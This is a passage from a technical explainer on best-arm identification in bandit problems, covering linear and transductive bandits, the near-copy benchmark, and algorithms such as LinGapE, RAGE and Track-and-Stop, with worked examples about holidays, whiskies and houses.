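With H2 in place of H, Successive Rejects and the two tracking rules do about equally well. On instances based on 80 fashion advertisements and 31 films, the tracking rules made fewer errors than Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving.

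### Choosing a rule

With two equally noisy options, splitting the questions equally is hard to improve on. With more than two options, Simple Tracking seems a good default, and Komiyama, Jang and Honda recommend it for most uses. Successive Rejects is nearly as good if the budget is certain, and its schedule is easier to explain to the people who carry it out.

Sequential Halving is useful when answers come back slowly. If a company emails questions about eight options to a panel, it has to pause only twice to look at the results, compared with six times for Successive Rejects. Top-two sampling with a random leader is also reasonable for a half-hour session where an error rate of a few percent is acceptable. Its weakness matters most when the budget is large and errors must be extremely rare.

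Sometimes the limit is on losses instead of questions. A website that tests new designs on real visitors may accept only a certain total loss compared with its current design. Nouli and colleagues adapt Sequential Halving to this case. A visitor who responds better than the current design's average adds to the remaining loss budget. Losses per query are higher in early rounds because the bad designs are still in the test, so their method can give those rounds a larger share of the budget.

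None of these rules measures how reliable a particular recommendation is. The user can check this by applying Track-and-Stop's likelihood-ratio test to the final answers. A wrong recommendation passes this test with probability at most δ. If the recommendation fails, it may still be the best guess available, but the budget was too small to certify it.

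## What if one answer tells us about many options?

Someone who gives one beach holiday a high score will probably like other beach holidays too. The procedures described so far mostly ignore such connections, so they have to ask about every option. The *linear model* is the simplest way to use them. It describes each option by d known features and takes its mean value to be a weighted sum of them:

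x·θ = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x_dθ_d.

Here x is the list of an option's features, and θ, the reward parameter, is the list of unknown weights on those features. If a booking site has 10,000 holidays with ten features each, the assistant has to learn about ten unknown numbers instead of 10,000.

Suppose every beach day adds a fixed number of points to a three-day trip, and every hiking day adds another fixed number. Trip 1 has two beach days and one hiking day, so its features are (2, 1). Trip 2 is (1, 2), and trip 3, which is all beach, is (3, 0). Trip 3's features are twice trip 1's minus trip 2's, so an assistant can estimate trip 3's value as twice trip 1's average score minus trip 2's, without asking about trip 3. If the assistant has n answers about each of trips 1 and 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this estimate has a variance of 4/n + 1/n = 5/n, compared with 1/n for each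 of the two trips it asked about.

### How certain is a difference?

*Least squares* extends this reasoning to any set of queries. It picks the weights θ̂ whose predictions come closest to the answers, as measured by the sum of squared errors. The calculation uses a matrix A, which adds up x xᵀ over all the queries so far. (x xᵀ is a d-by-d table with the product of features i and j in row i and column j.) The estimate is

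θ̂ = A⁻¹ · (the sum of each answer times its query's features).

Each answer is x·θ plus noise, so the error in θ̂ is A⁻¹ times the sum of the noise terms, each multiplied by its query's features. If the queries are fixed in advance, that sum has covariance σ²A, so θ̂ has covariance A⁻¹(σ²A)A⁻¹ = σ²A⁻¹.

To choose between two options, the learner only needs the *direction* y, the difference between their feature vectors. The product y·θ is the difference in value, and the variance of its estimate is

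σ² · yᵀA⁻¹y.

The square root of yᵀA⁻¹y, the norm of y under the inverse of A, measures how much uncertainty remains in the direction y. It depends on which queries the learner asked but not on the answers.

In the trip example, A is n times the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The direction from trip 1 to trip 3 is (1, −1), and the formula gives a variance of 2/n. The assistant knows the difference between the two trips more precisely than trip 3's value, which has a variance of 5/n. An error in trip 1's average pushes the estimates for both trips the same way, so part of it cancels in the difference.

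### A cone for each best option

The possible weights in the trip example form a plane, with points per beach day on one axis and points per hiking day on the other. Trip 3 is best where a beach day is worth more than a hiking day, trip 2 is best where it is worth less, and trip 1 always comes between them. Soare and colleagues divide the space of all possible θ in the same way, with one region for each option that could be best. Each region is a cone with its tip at zero, because doubling all the weights doubles every value and leaves the ranking unchanged.

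The answers so far give the learner a *confidence set*, a region around θ̂ that contains the true θ with probability at least 1−δ. With two features, it can be an ellipse. The learner may stop once the whole set lies inside one cone, because every θ in the set then has the same best option. The set can still be very long in directions that don't cross a boundary between cones. For example, the assistant can stop without knowing whether beach and hiking days are worth about one point each or about three, as long as it is sure which kind is worth more.

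*Towards Optimal and Efficient Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Zaki, Mohan and Gopalan, 2019) bases a querying rule on this picture. The learner asks whichever question most reduces the part of the ellipse outside the current leader's cone.

The same picture gives a formula for how hard an instance is. Let a rival have direction y, measured from the rival to the best option, and gap Δ = y·θ. If the learner asks n queries in proportions λ, then A = n·A(λ), where A(λ) is the sum of λ_x · x xᵀ over the options. The confidence set clears the boundary with this rival once the margin of error on the difference, some multiple c of its standard deviation, falls below the gap:

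c²σ² · yᵀA(λ)⁻¹y / n ≤ Δ², or n ≥ c²σ² · yᵀA(λ)⁻¹y / Δ².

The set has to clear every boundary of the cone, so the rival that needs the most queries determines n. The best design makes that largest number as small as possible. Apart from c²σ², the number of queries is therefore

H_lin = min over designs λ of the max over rivals of yᵀA(λ)⁻¹y / Δ².

Soare and colleagues proposed this quantity as the complexity of the linear problem. It also gives a lower bound for every δ-correct procedure when the noise is normal. Jedra and Proutiere (2020) explain in *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* that the characteristic time T* is 2σ²H_lin, and that the expected number of queries is at least T*·kl(1−δ, δ). For δ = 0.05 and σ = 1, this bound is 5.3 times H_lin. If the options have no features in common, yᵀA(λ)⁻¹y is 1/λ_1 + 1/λ_a, and the formula reduces to the T* of the ordinary problem.

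### Certain values or certain differences

The best design depends on θ, which determines both the best option and the gaps. Two substitutes from the theory of experimental design need only the features, so a learner can compute them before asking anything.

The *G-optimal design* makes the least certain value estimate as certain as possible by minimizing the largest xᵀA(λ)⁻¹x over all options. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this minimum is always exactly d, provided the options' features span all d dimensions. After n queries, the least certain value then has a variance of dσ²/n, however many options there are. A difference between two values has at most four times the variance of the less certain one, so

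H_lin ≤ 4d/Δmin².

If the smallest gap on the booking site with ten features is half a point, H_lin is at most 160. If all 10,000 holidays were unrelated and every rival had that gap, the sum H would be about 40,000.

The *XY design* minimizes the largest yᵀA(λ)⁻¹y over all pairs of options, so it makes the least certain difference as certain as possible. Soare and colleagues give a simple case with one feature in which this standard is much easier to meet. In holiday terms, suppose the two options are ten days and nine days at the same resort, and each day adds the same number of points. One answer about the ten-day stay, with a standard deviation of 1, gives the value of a day with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimated value of the ten-day stay then has a variance of 1, but the estimated difference between the two stays has a variance of only 0.01.

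Judging each option by its own uncertain value can also lead a learner to the wrong rival. Xu, Honda and Sugiyama (2017), in *Fully adaptive algorithm for pure exploration in linear bandits*, describe three options with features (−10, 10), (−9, 10) and (−1, 0). The learner is already sure that the first weight is about −1. Its best guess for the second weight is 0, but it is very unsure, so the estimated values are 10, 9 and 1. Options 1 and 2 contain the same amount of the second feature, so option 1 is one point better whatever the second weight is. Only option 3 could still beat option 1, which would happen if the second weight were below −0.9. A learner that looked at each value separately would instead pick option 2 as the rival, because it has a high estimate and a wide margin of error.

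Sharing a model doesn't always help. In another of Soare and colleagues' examples, there are two options, with features (1, ε/2) and (1, −ε/2) for some small ε. Under an equal split, the estimated difference in their values has a variance of 4/n, the same as if the options were unrelated. This is because neither feature vector is a multiple of the other, even though they are almost identical, and there is no third option to ask about.

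### The near-copy benchmark

Adding the right third option can make an enormous difference, as a standard test from Soare and colleagues shows. The options are the basis vectors e₁ to e_d, where e_i has one unit of feature i and none of the others, and a near-copy of e₁:

x′ = cos(0.01)·e₁ + sin(0.01)·e₂.

The near-copy has 0.99995 units of feature 1 and 0.01 units of feature 2. The true θ is 2e₁, so only feature 1 has any value. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.

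Option e₁ is worth 2, x′ is worth 2cos(0.01) = 1.9999, and all the others are worth 0. The near-copy's gap is therefore 0.0001, and every other gap is 2. The direction that matters is

y = e₁ − x′ = (0.00005, −0.01, 0, …, 0),

which lies almost entirely along feature 2. The near-copy would be better than e₁ if 0.01·θ₂ were greater than 0.00005·θ₁, which for θ₁ = 2 means that θ₂ would have to be above 0.01. The learner thus has to find out whether the second weight is really 0 or slightly more than 0.01. An answer about e₂ is exactly that weight plus noise, and 10,000 such answers bring its standard deviation down to 0.01. So the most useful query is about an option worth 0, which a learner would rule out almost immediately as a choice.

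**The right design.** Xu and colleagues give a convenient formula for the best design when only one direction matters. Write y as a weighted sum of the options' features, with weights w_i. The same weighted sum of the options' average scores estimates the difference in value, with variance Σ w_i²/(λ_i n). This is smallest when each λ_i is proportional to |w_i|, and it then equals (Σ|w_i|)²/n. The learner should use the weighted sum with the smallest total weight. In the benchmark, the weights are 0.00005 on e₁ and −0.01 on e₂, so 99.5% of the queries should be about e₂. The complexity is

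(0.00005 + 0.01)² / 0.0001² ≈ 10,100.

The remaining basis vectors have such large gaps that about 0.0025% of the queries is enough for each, so extra dimensions add almost nothing.

**Equal questions about the basis vectors.** With λ = 1/d for each basis vector, A(λ) is the identity matrix divided by d, and the complexity is

d · (0.00005² + 0.01²) / 0.0001² ≈ 10,000·d.

This is also the G-optimal design for the benchmark, and the XY design is practically the same. Both divide effort equally among the features, although only one is hard to learn enough about.

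**Treating e₁ and x′ as unrelated.** A learner that splits its questions equally between the two close options gets a variance of 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4 per query, and the complexity is

4 / 0.0001² = 400 million.

| Where the questions go | Complexity for d = 10 | Minimum number of questions at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% to e₂, nearly all the rest to e₁ | 10,100 | 54,000 |
| Equally to e₁, …, e₁₀ | 100,000 | 530,000 |
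| Half to e₁, half to x′ | 400 million | 2.1 billion |

The worst design needs about 40,000 times as many questions as the best one. A factor of 10,000 arises because e₂ has a hundred times as much of feature 2 as x′, with the same noise. The remaining factor of four comes from putting nearly all the questions on one option instead of splitting them between two.

Knowing the linear formula doesn't help a learner that only asks about e₁ and x′. Their feature vectors are not multiples of each other, so least squares gives the same variance of 4/n. Top-two sampling, as designed for unrelated options, would choose its questions this way.

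The benchmark also shows how loose the general bounds can be. Under the XY design, the least certain difference has a variance of about 2d/n. Dividing by the smallest gap squared gives a bound of 200 million·d, which is 20,000 times what the same design needs. The bound combines the largest variance with the smallest gap, but the direction with the smallest gap, from x′ to e₁, is very short and therefore easy to estimate.

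Degenne, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Gamification of Pure Exploration for Linear Bandits*, ran an easier version with two dimensions, an angle of 0.1, θ = e₁ and δ = 0.01. The ideal design puts 95% of the questions on e₂ and 5% on e₁, and the lower bound is about 3,970 questions. Their method, LinGame, needed 7,135 on average, with 72% about e₂ and 1.5% about the near-copy. An earlier method that uses the linear structure less effectively needed 8,705 and used a fifth of them on the near-copy.

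### How much should the benchmark count for?

Few people would care about a difference of 0.0001 points. If any option within 0.01 of the best is acceptable, the margin on the near-copy only has to fall below 0.0101. Asking about each basis vector equally often then has a complexity of about d instead of 10,000·d. The choice of questions still matters, since splitting the questions between e₁ and x′ would have a complexity of about 39,000 even with this tolerance.

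The number of questions in the benchmark grows like one over the gap, instead of the usual one over the gap squared. All the options have the same length and θ points along e₁, so a small error in angle lowers the value by only about the square of that error. Jedra and Proutiere prove a similar result for a learner that can choose any point on a sphere in d dimensions. For θ of a fixed length, finding a point within ε of the best takes on the order of (d/ε)·log(1/δ) queries.

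A more serious worry is that the ideal design never asks about x′. Its estimate of x′ relies entirely on the linear formula, which has to be accurate to within 0.0001. If x′ had extra value of 0.0002 points that the features miss, it would be the best option, and no number of answers about e₂ would reveal this. The trip example has the same weakness. If a third day at the beach is worth less than the first, the assistant will overrate the all-beach trip, however many answers it gets about the other two. It seems sensible for an assistant to ask some questions about the leading options themselves, even when these questions are inefficient under the model.

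### Algorithms that learn where to ask

Choosing the right design for the benchmark requires knowing that e₁ and x′ are the close pair. A learner has to discover this from the answers, but the simplest margins of error hold only for queries fixed in advance. When queries depended on earlier answers, Soare and colleagues used margins wider by a factor of about √d, which multiplies the number of queries needed by about d. Their adaptive method avoids this by working in phases, fixing a design at the start of each phase and discarding the answers from earlier phases.

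Xu and colleagues' method, LinGapE, was the first to use all past answers to choose each query. It works as follows:

1. Take the option with the highest estimated value as the leader.
2. Take as the challenger the rival that could still beat the leader by the most, given the margin of error on their difference.
3. Ask the query that most reduces the uncertainty of that difference, which may be about neither of them.

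The third step is what top-two sampling lacks. In the benchmark, the leader and challenger soon become e₁ and x′, and the method then asks about e₂. Xu and colleagues also showed that a more careful analysis avoids the extra factor of d, and in their experiments LinGapE needed about a tenth as many queries as existing methods. Their guarantee applies when the learner follows the best proportions for the current pair. A simpler version picks whichever single query helps most at the moment, and it performed well without a guarantee. (Degenne and colleagues point out that Zaki and colleagues' rule is equivalent to this version.)

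LinGapE starts by querying every option once. With 10,000 holidays, that means 10,000 questions before it begins to choose, although ten well-chosen holidays would give a rough estimate of all ten weights.

Tao, Blanco and Zhou (2018), in *Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits with Linear Dimension Dependency*, studied how the number of queries grows with d. Soare and colleagues' guarantee included a term of order d² because they rounded a design to whole numbers of queries. Tao and colleagues replaced least squares with a randomized estimator and obtained a query count that grows in proportion to d. They also proposed an algorithm whose query count depends only on the gaps of the best d options.

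*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) shows why this can still be wasteful. If the closest d−1 rivals all have identical features, the learner only needs to rule them out once, but a sum over their gaps counts them d−1 times. Tao and colleagues' method also uses a G-optimal design, which is meant to estimate each option's value precisely, when the learner needs precise estimates of the differences between options. In a test with options scattered over a sphere in five dimensions, their method needed many more queries than Fiez and colleagues' elimination method, which chooses queries to estimate those differences.

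### Reaching the lower bound

Jedra and Proutiere adapted Track-and-Stop, which follows the best design for its current estimates, to the linear model. If the queries so far leave some direction too uncertain, their method asks about one of d options picked beforehand to cover all the features, so it never has to query every option. As δ goes to zero, its number of queries grows at the rate set by the lower bound, even if it recomputes the design only rarely, for example after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 queries. Its stopping threshold depends on the number of features but not on the number of options.

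Jedra and Proutiere tested their method on problems with two features and δ = 0.05. It needed 425 queries on average with 1,000 options and 453 with 10,000. A typical run followed designs that used only about five options. Fiez and colleagues' method needed 1,148 and 1,479 queries on the same problems. Even a learner given the ideal design from the start needed 476 and 565, because it used an older stopping rule that becomes stricter as the number of options grows. With a more cautious threshold, Jedra and Proutiere's method needed about 1,400 queries for 1,000 options, more than Fiez and colleagues' method. Much of the advantage in these tests therefore seems to come from the stopping rule.

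Degenne and colleagues treat the design problem as a game, which avoids having to solve it in full. The learner chooses proportions for its queries, and an opponent chooses the alternative θ that those queries are worst at ruling out. Both players make one move per query, and over time the learner's proportions approach the best design. The method matches the lower bound in the limit, although the proof assumes a known maximum length for θ. In a two-dimensional version of the near-copy problem with a wider angle, it was slightly slower than LinGapE, which has no proof that it matches the bound.

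Liu and colleagues simplified the game further in 2025 with a rule called *Frank–Wolfe self-play*. An experimenter counts the queries about each option, and a skeptic counts how often it has proposed each rival. At each step, the skeptic proposes the rival with the least evidence against it. The experimenter chooses the query that most increases the evidence against the proposed rivals, weighting each rival by how often the skeptic has proposed it. The rule has no settings to tune and no target proportions to track.

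This simplicity is useful because linear problems can have many equally good designs. Liu and colleagues give an example with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and true weights (1, 0). The best designs give half the queries to option 2 and divide the other half between options 1 and 3 in any proportion, since both reveal the first weight equally well. A procedure that tracks the best design for its current estimates may keep switching between equally good designs. In linear problems, the evidence against different rivals also doesn't have to balance, so the balancing condition that guides top-two sampling can fail. Liu and colleagues proved that self-play reaches the best possible rate of evidence when the true values are known. For unknown values, they combined self-play with random draws from the posterior and tested that version in simulations.

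Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) report in *Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers* that methods matching the lower bound as δ goes to zero now exist for a wide range of structured problems with a single correct answer. Degenne and colleagues think the stopping rule has the most room for improvement at ordinary values of δ. In their experiments, the actual error rates were orders of magnitude below δ, so the learner could have stopped much earlier. Their stopping threshold is high enough to allow for errors in the estimate of θ in every direction at once, although only errors in the directions between the best option and its rivals can change the choice.

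## What if the questions we can ask differ from the options we must choose between?

In the near-copy benchmark, the most useful question was about an option the learner would never choose. When an answer about one thing reveals the value of another, the questions don't have to be about the options. An agent helping someone buy a house can't have them live in each house for a month, but it can ask how much they would value a garden.

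Fiez and colleagues named this the *transductive linear bandit problem* in 2019. The learner has a set X of queries and a set Z of options, all described by the same d features. A query x returns x·θ plus noise, and an option z is worth z·θ. The learner must name the best option in Z with probability at least 1−δ, using as few queries from X as possible. If X and Z are the same set, this is the linear problem from the last section.

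One of their examples is a bartender who wants to recommend an expensive whisky. The bartender pours affordable ones first and infers the patron's tastes from the reactions, so the queries are a subset of the options. In drug discovery, the options can be a subset of the queries. A laboratory can test compounds and doses that would be unsafe for patients, and these tests may reveal more about θ than tests of the approved ones. If the response is proportional to the dose and the noise stays the same, a test at ten times the permitted dose gives a hundred times as much information. For the house buyer, the two sets don't overlap, because each question is about a single attribute and each option is a whole house.

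### What the lower bound measures

The complexity has the same form as before, except that the design λ now divides the questions among the queries in X, while the directions come from the options in Z:

The difficulty of identifying the best option is H_lin = min_λ max_z yᵀA(λ)⁻¹y / (y·θ)², which takes the hardest rival z under the best design λ. The design sets the share of queries given to each available question, and A(λ) is the information matrix it produces. The vector y is the best option's features minus z's, and θ is the unknown vector of feature weights. The numerator is therefore proportional to the variance of the estimated gap in value between the two options, and the denominator is the square of the true gap.

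As before, the numerator is the variance per query of an estimated difference, and the denominator is the squared gap. The numerator now depends on how well the queries in X cover a direction between two options in Z. The minimum number of queries at δ = 0.05 and σ = 1 is still 5.3 times H_lin. (Fiez and colleagues give a smaller constant, because their proof leaves out a factor of 1/2 in the divergence between two normal distributions.)

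The proof looks for the alternative θ′ that makes a given rival tie with the best option and is hardest to tell apart from θ. For a design λ it is

θ′ = θ − (y·θ / yᵀA(λ)⁻¹y) · A(λ)⁻¹y.

Each query then provides, on average, (y·θ)² / (2σ² · yᵀA(λ)⁻¹y) of evidence against θ′. Apart from the factor 2σ², this is the reciprocal of the fraction in H_lin.

The bartender needs many more tastings when the patron can taste only the affordable whiskies. Suppose the whiskies differ only in how smoky they are, and each unit of smoke adds 0.2 points for this patron. The two affordable whiskies have 2 and 4 units of smoke, and the two expensive ones have 0 and 10. The difference between the expensive whiskies is five times the difference between the affordable ones, so the bartender estimates it by multiplying the difference between the affordable whiskies' average scores by five. With half the tastings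 on each affordable whisky, the numerator is 5² × 4 = 100. The gap between the expensive whiskies is 2 points, so the complexity is 100/2² = 25. If the patron could taste the expensive whiskies, the complexity would be 4/2² = 1. At δ = 0.05 and σ = 1, the bartender needs at least 130 tastings of the affordable whiskies, compared with five or six of the expensive ones.

Sometimes the available queries can't determine the best option. If every affordable whisky had the same amount of smoke, no number of tastings would reveal whether the patron likes smoke. For such cases, Kim (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits*, defines the numerator as infinite whenever a direction is not a weighted sum of the queries the design uses.

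### Three houses

An agent is choosing among three houses for a buyer. It can ask how much the buyer values one more room, a garden or a garage, so the queries are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The answers are noisy. The buyer's true weights are θ = (0.05, 0.5, 0.3).

| House | Rooms, garden, garage | Value | Best house minus this one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1, 0) | 0.75 | – | – |
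| 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 0.55 | (0, 1, −1) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (5, 0, 0) | 0.25 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 |

All three houses have five rooms, so the first attribute cancels in every difference. With proportions λ₂ for the garden and λ₃ for the garage, the two fractions in the complexity are

(1/λ₂ + 1/λ₃) / 0.2² for house 2, and (1/λ₂) / 0.5² for house 3.

An equal split minimizes the first fraction, at 4/0.04 = 100, and makes the second 2/0.25 = 8. The complexity is therefore 100, and under the best design the agent never asks about rooms. At δ = 0.05 and σ = 1 it needs at least 530 questions, the same number as for two unrelated options with a gap of 0.2. The hardest alternative to rule out lowers the garden's weight to 0.4 and raises the garage's to 0.4.

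Now suppose the agent instead estimates the value of every house, to within half the smallest gap, so that the estimates can't put the houses in the wrong order. An error in the value of a room counts five times over in the value of a house, which multiplies its variance by 25. The least certain value has a variance per question of

25/λ₁ + 1/λ₂, with λ₂ = λ₃.

The minimum of this expression is (5 + √2)² ≈ 41.1, reached when 78% of the questions are about rooms and 11% each are about the garden and the garage. Dividing by 0.1² gives about 4,100, compared with 100 for choosing the best house. The larger variance multiplies the number by about ten, and needing each value to within half a gap multiplies it by another four.

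The agent that only chooses learns nothing about the first entry of θ. It knows that house 1 beats house 2 by about 0.2 points, but house 1 could be worth 0.75 points or 50. It could leave out rooms without knowing θ, because the cancellation depends only on the features. The XY design gives the same half-and-half split in this example.

### RAGE, round by round

In general, the best design depends on which options are close to the best, and the learner has to find that out. The algorithm of Fiez and colleagues, called RAGE (Randomized Adaptive Gap Elimination), starts with all the options and does the following in round t, for noise with a standard deviation of 1:

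1. Compute the XY design for the options still in the running. Let ρ be the variance per query of the least certain difference under this design.
2. Set the number of queries to N = 8 · 4^(t+1) · ρ · ln(|Z|²/δ_t), where |Z| is the number of options at the start and δ_t = δ/t².
3. Round the design to whole numbers of queries, and ask them.
4. Estimate θ by least squares from this round's answers alone.
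5. Drop every option whose estimated value is at least 1/2^(t+2) below another's.

The number of queries in step 2 is large enough that, with probability at least 1−δ_t, every estimated difference is within 1/2^(t+2) of the truth. The best option then can't appear to be that far behind another, so it stays. An option with a gap above 1/2^(t+1) must appear to be at least 1/2^(t+2) behind the best one, so it goes. The first round thus removes gaps above 1/4, the second removes gaps above 1/8, and so on. (The allowances δ/t² add up to about 1.64δ, so a strict guarantee needs slightly smaller ones, such as half as much in each round.)

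Like Soare and colleagues' adaptive method, RAGE discards the answers from earlier rounds to avoid wider margins of error. Each halving of the margin takes four times as many queries, so when ρ stays the same, all the earlier rounds together use only about a third as many queries as the last one.

For the three houses with δ = 0.05, ρ is 4 and RAGE asks 512 · ln(180), or about 2,660, questions in the first round, half about the garden and half about the garage. House 3 is certain to be eliminated in this round. House 2 has a gap of 0.2, so the guarantee covers it only in the second round, but it has a 97% chance of failing the first round's threshold of 1/8. RAGE therefore usually stops after the first round, having asked about five times the minimum of 530 questions. In the other 3% of cases, it asks another 13,500.

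Step 3 requires careful rounding because a design can assign a fractional number of queries, such as 0.4. Rounding every number down can remove a query that the estimate depends on, while rounding every number up can add many queries if the design uses many different ones. In their experiments, Fiez and colleagues used a method from Friedrich Pukelsheim's textbook on optimal design. It reduces the numbers slightly and rounds them up, then adds or removes single queries where this distorts the proportions least. It needs at least (d(d+1)/2 + 1)/ε queries per round to keep the variance within a factor of 1+ε of the design's, which is 35 queries for three features and ε = 1/5. Their theory uses a newer method whose proven minimum, 180d/ε², grows only in proportion to d but is 13,500 queries in the same case, so the older method is more practical for small problems.

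The total number of queries is at most of order

H_lin · log(1/Δmin) · log(|Z|²/δ),

apart from a doubly logarithmic term and the minimum for rounding. The factor log(1/Δmin) is the number of rounds. Each round costs at most a constant times H_lin, up to the other logarithm, for two reasons. The surviving options in round t have gaps of at most 1/2^t, so the best design for the whole problem must already estimate their differences from the best option about that precisely. And the difference between any two survivors is the difference between two such directions, so its variance is at most four times as large. Fiez and colleagues suspect that a better analysis would remove the factor log(1/Δmin).

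### When there are trillions of options

The other logarithm in the guarantee, log(|Z|²/δ), includes the number of options because all the estimated differences must be accurate at the same time. This adds little when the options are three houses. But suppose an agent must choose the best ten films out of 100 and can ask about one film at a time. Each possible set of ten is an option, so there are about 17 trillion options. The natural logarithm of that number is about 30, while ln(1/δ) is only about 3 for δ = 0.05.

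Katz-Samuels, Jain and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Empirical Process Approach to the Union Bound* that this can greatly exaggerate the difficulty. If a thousand rivals have almost the same features, an estimate that is accurate for one is accurate for all, but the logarithm comes from counting a thousand separate chances of error. The paper replaces the logarithm with a *Gaussian width*, the expected value of the largest error among the rivals when each error is divided by that rival's gap. Its algorithm, Peace, also eliminates options in rounds, but chooses designs that keep both this width and the largest single variance small.

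The width doesn't depend on δ, so it disappears from the theory for very small δ. At δ = 0.05, however, it can account for most of the queries. Katz-Samuels and colleagues proved that a learner can't avoid it merely by knowing θ. If it fixes its queries in advance and recommends the option with the highest estimated value, it needs at least a constant times

γ* + H_lin · log(1/δ)

queries, where γ* is the square of the width under the best design for it. Peace comes close to this without knowing θ. For problems like the film example, where listing every option is impossible, they built a faster version that only needs a way to find the best set for any given weights. In their experiments it often needed about a tenth as many queries as existing methods. They also proposed the first method for the transductive problem with a fixed budget.

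### Can the agent write all its questions in advance?

A questionnaire written beforehand and sent to many people at once is much more convenient than one that changes with every answer. For the three houses, a fixed questionnaire is as good as any. In general, a fixed design based on the true θ is nearly as good as any, since Fiez and colleagues show that it comes within a factor of order log|Z| of the lower bound. But it is hard to choose that design without knowing θ.

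Fiez and colleagues proved that a design fixed in this way can need more queries than an adaptive one by a factor of order d. Their construction groups the options into pairs of near-copies. With 20 features, for example, there are 20 options in ten pairs. The two options in a pair point in directions 0.1 radians apart, and options in different pairs share no features. The queries are the options themselves, and θ equals one of them. That option is the best, but it beats its partner by only 0.005 points, while every option outside the pair has a value of zero.

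A few rough questions are enough to find the right pair, and separating its two members has a complexity of 4/0.005², or about 160,000. A fixed design must divide its questions among all ten pairs, because any of them could be the right one, so its complexity is 1.6 million.

### RAGE in simulations

Fiez and colleagues compared RAGE with other methods on four problems, with δ = 0.05 and 20 runs of each method. No method returned the wrong option in any run.

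On the first, the near-copy benchmark, RAGE performed about as well as the best existing methods and a learner given the ideal design. The adaptive methods clearly beat the fixed XY design. LinGapE did well with few dimensions and options but fell behind as their number grew.

The second problem was built to show why. It has two features and θ = (1, 0). One option lies along θ, a second points 135 degrees away, and all the others are scattered around 45 degrees, with gaps of about 0.3. The second option is the most informative to ask about, and its answers help rule out the whole cluster at once. LinGapE starts by asking about every option, so its number of queries grew in proportion to the number of options, while RAGE concentrated on the informative one. The third problem was the five-dimensional sphere from the last section, on which RAGE beat Tao and colleagues' method. In that problem,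 θ was one of the two closest options, moved 1% of the way towards the other.

Only the fourth problem was transductive. Its queries were d single attributes. Half of the options were each a single attribute from the first half of the list. The other half were near-copies of these, each turned by an angle of 0.1 towards an attribute from the second half. Only the first attribute had any value, so the best option was that attribute alone, and its near-copy scored 0.005 points less. The existing methods didn't cover this problem, so Fiez and colleagues compared RAGE with a fixed XY design and with a learner that was given the best option and all the gaps. RAGE needed far fewer queries than the fixed design.

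With 20 attributes, the complexity formula gives about 450 for the ideal design and about 44,000 for the XY design for all pairs of options. The ideal design puts over 90% of its queries on the one attribute that separates the best option from its near-copy. The XY design puts 91% of its queries on the first ten attributes, which matter for most of the differences between options, and less than 1% on the attribute that decides the choice. RAGE can move its queries to that attribute as soon as it has eliminated the worthless options.

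### When near-ties are acceptable

In both the paired options and the transductive simulation, the hard part is detecting a difference of 0.005 points. If the person accepts near-ties, most of the advantage of adapting disappears. Fiez and colleagues note that RAGE can stop early once every remaining option is good enough.

Maiti, Xu and Jamieson (2026), in *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, studied how much adapting can help when the queries are the options themselves and any option within ε of the best will do. They compared the number of queries needed in the worst case over θ. For several natural sets of options, adapting reduces this number by at most a logarithmic factor. These sets include all the points in a ball, every combination of d yes/no features, and every choice of m items from a list of d, as long as m is a small enough fraction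 of d. An agent choosing ten films out of 300 could therefore probably use a fixed questionnaire without needing many more queries.

They also constructed a set for which the saving is much larger. Its options form k separate groups, each a ball in its own d dimensions. A fixed design must be able to find a good option in whichever group is best, which takes on the order of k·d²/ε² queries. An adaptive learner first estimates the value of each group's best option without identifying that option. To do this, it queries random directions in the group several times each, averages the answers for each direction, then squares the averages and combines them. This takes only about d/ε² queries per group, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the learner then searches only the group with the highest estimate. With 100 groups of 100 dimensions, the total falls from about 1,000,000/ε² to 56,000/ε², leaving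 out constants.

When several options are acceptable, the learner can also choose which one to verify. *Choosing Answers in ε-Best-Answer Identification for Linear Bandits* (Jourdan and Degenne, 2022) shows for the transductive problem that the option with the highest estimated value is not always the right one to pick, because a slightly worse option may be easier to prove acceptable. A learner that always tries to verify the apparent best option can therefore need more queries than necessary, even as δ goes to zero.

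### When the person's baseline keeps changing

All these methods assume that x·θ accounts for everything in an answer except independent noise. But people who are in a good mood may score everything two points higher, and some people give high scores to everything. *Semiparametric* models allow for this by adding a baseline:

answer = x·θ + ν + noise,

where ν can change with every question. It can follow any pattern and even depend on earlier answers, as long as its value is settled before the learner picks the next query. *Experimental Design for Semiparametric Bandits* (2025) developed query designs for this model, and Kim extended them to the transductive problem in 2026.

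To remove the baseline, the learner picks each query at random, with fixed probabilities. It then subtracts the average query's features from the features of the query it asked, and fits the answers to these centered features. If it asks about a garden or a garage with equal probability, the centered features are (0, ½, −½) or (0, −½, ½). A good mood raises the answer by the same amount either way, so its effects cancel on average. The choice must be random because if the learner always asked about the garden in the morning and the garage in the evening, it couldn't distinguish a preference for gardens from a better mood in the morning.

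Because the baseline affects every answer equally, only differences between queries are informative. Kim's lower bound is therefore the transductive complexity after subtracting the features of one reference query from all the others. To see why, suppose the baseline always equals the negative of the reference query's value. Then answers about that query are pure noise, and every other answer reveals only how much its query differs from the reference. The choice of reference changes the bound by at most a factor of four.

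With the three houses, this means the agent can still learn that the buyer values a garden more than a garage, so it can compare houses 1 and 2. But houses 1 and 3 differ only in that one has a garden, and the agent can't tell whether the buyer values a garden at all or just gives high scores that day, so the complexity is infinite. The agent needs another query to serve as a zero point, such as asking the buyer to score a plot with no rooms, garden or garage. "Do nothing" has the same role in a clinical trial.

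To choose the proportions, Kim takes the XY design for the shifted queries, halves all its shares, and gives the other half of the queries to the reference. In the example, half the questions are about the empty plot, a quarter about the garden, and a quarter about the garage. The complexity is then 200, twice the value without a baseline. In general, this allocation keeps the variance of the least certain difference within four times the best value for the shifted queries. Kim's full algorithm works in rounds, like RAGE, and mixes in a second design that keeps the estimates stable. Its number of queries matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and an additional term of order d².

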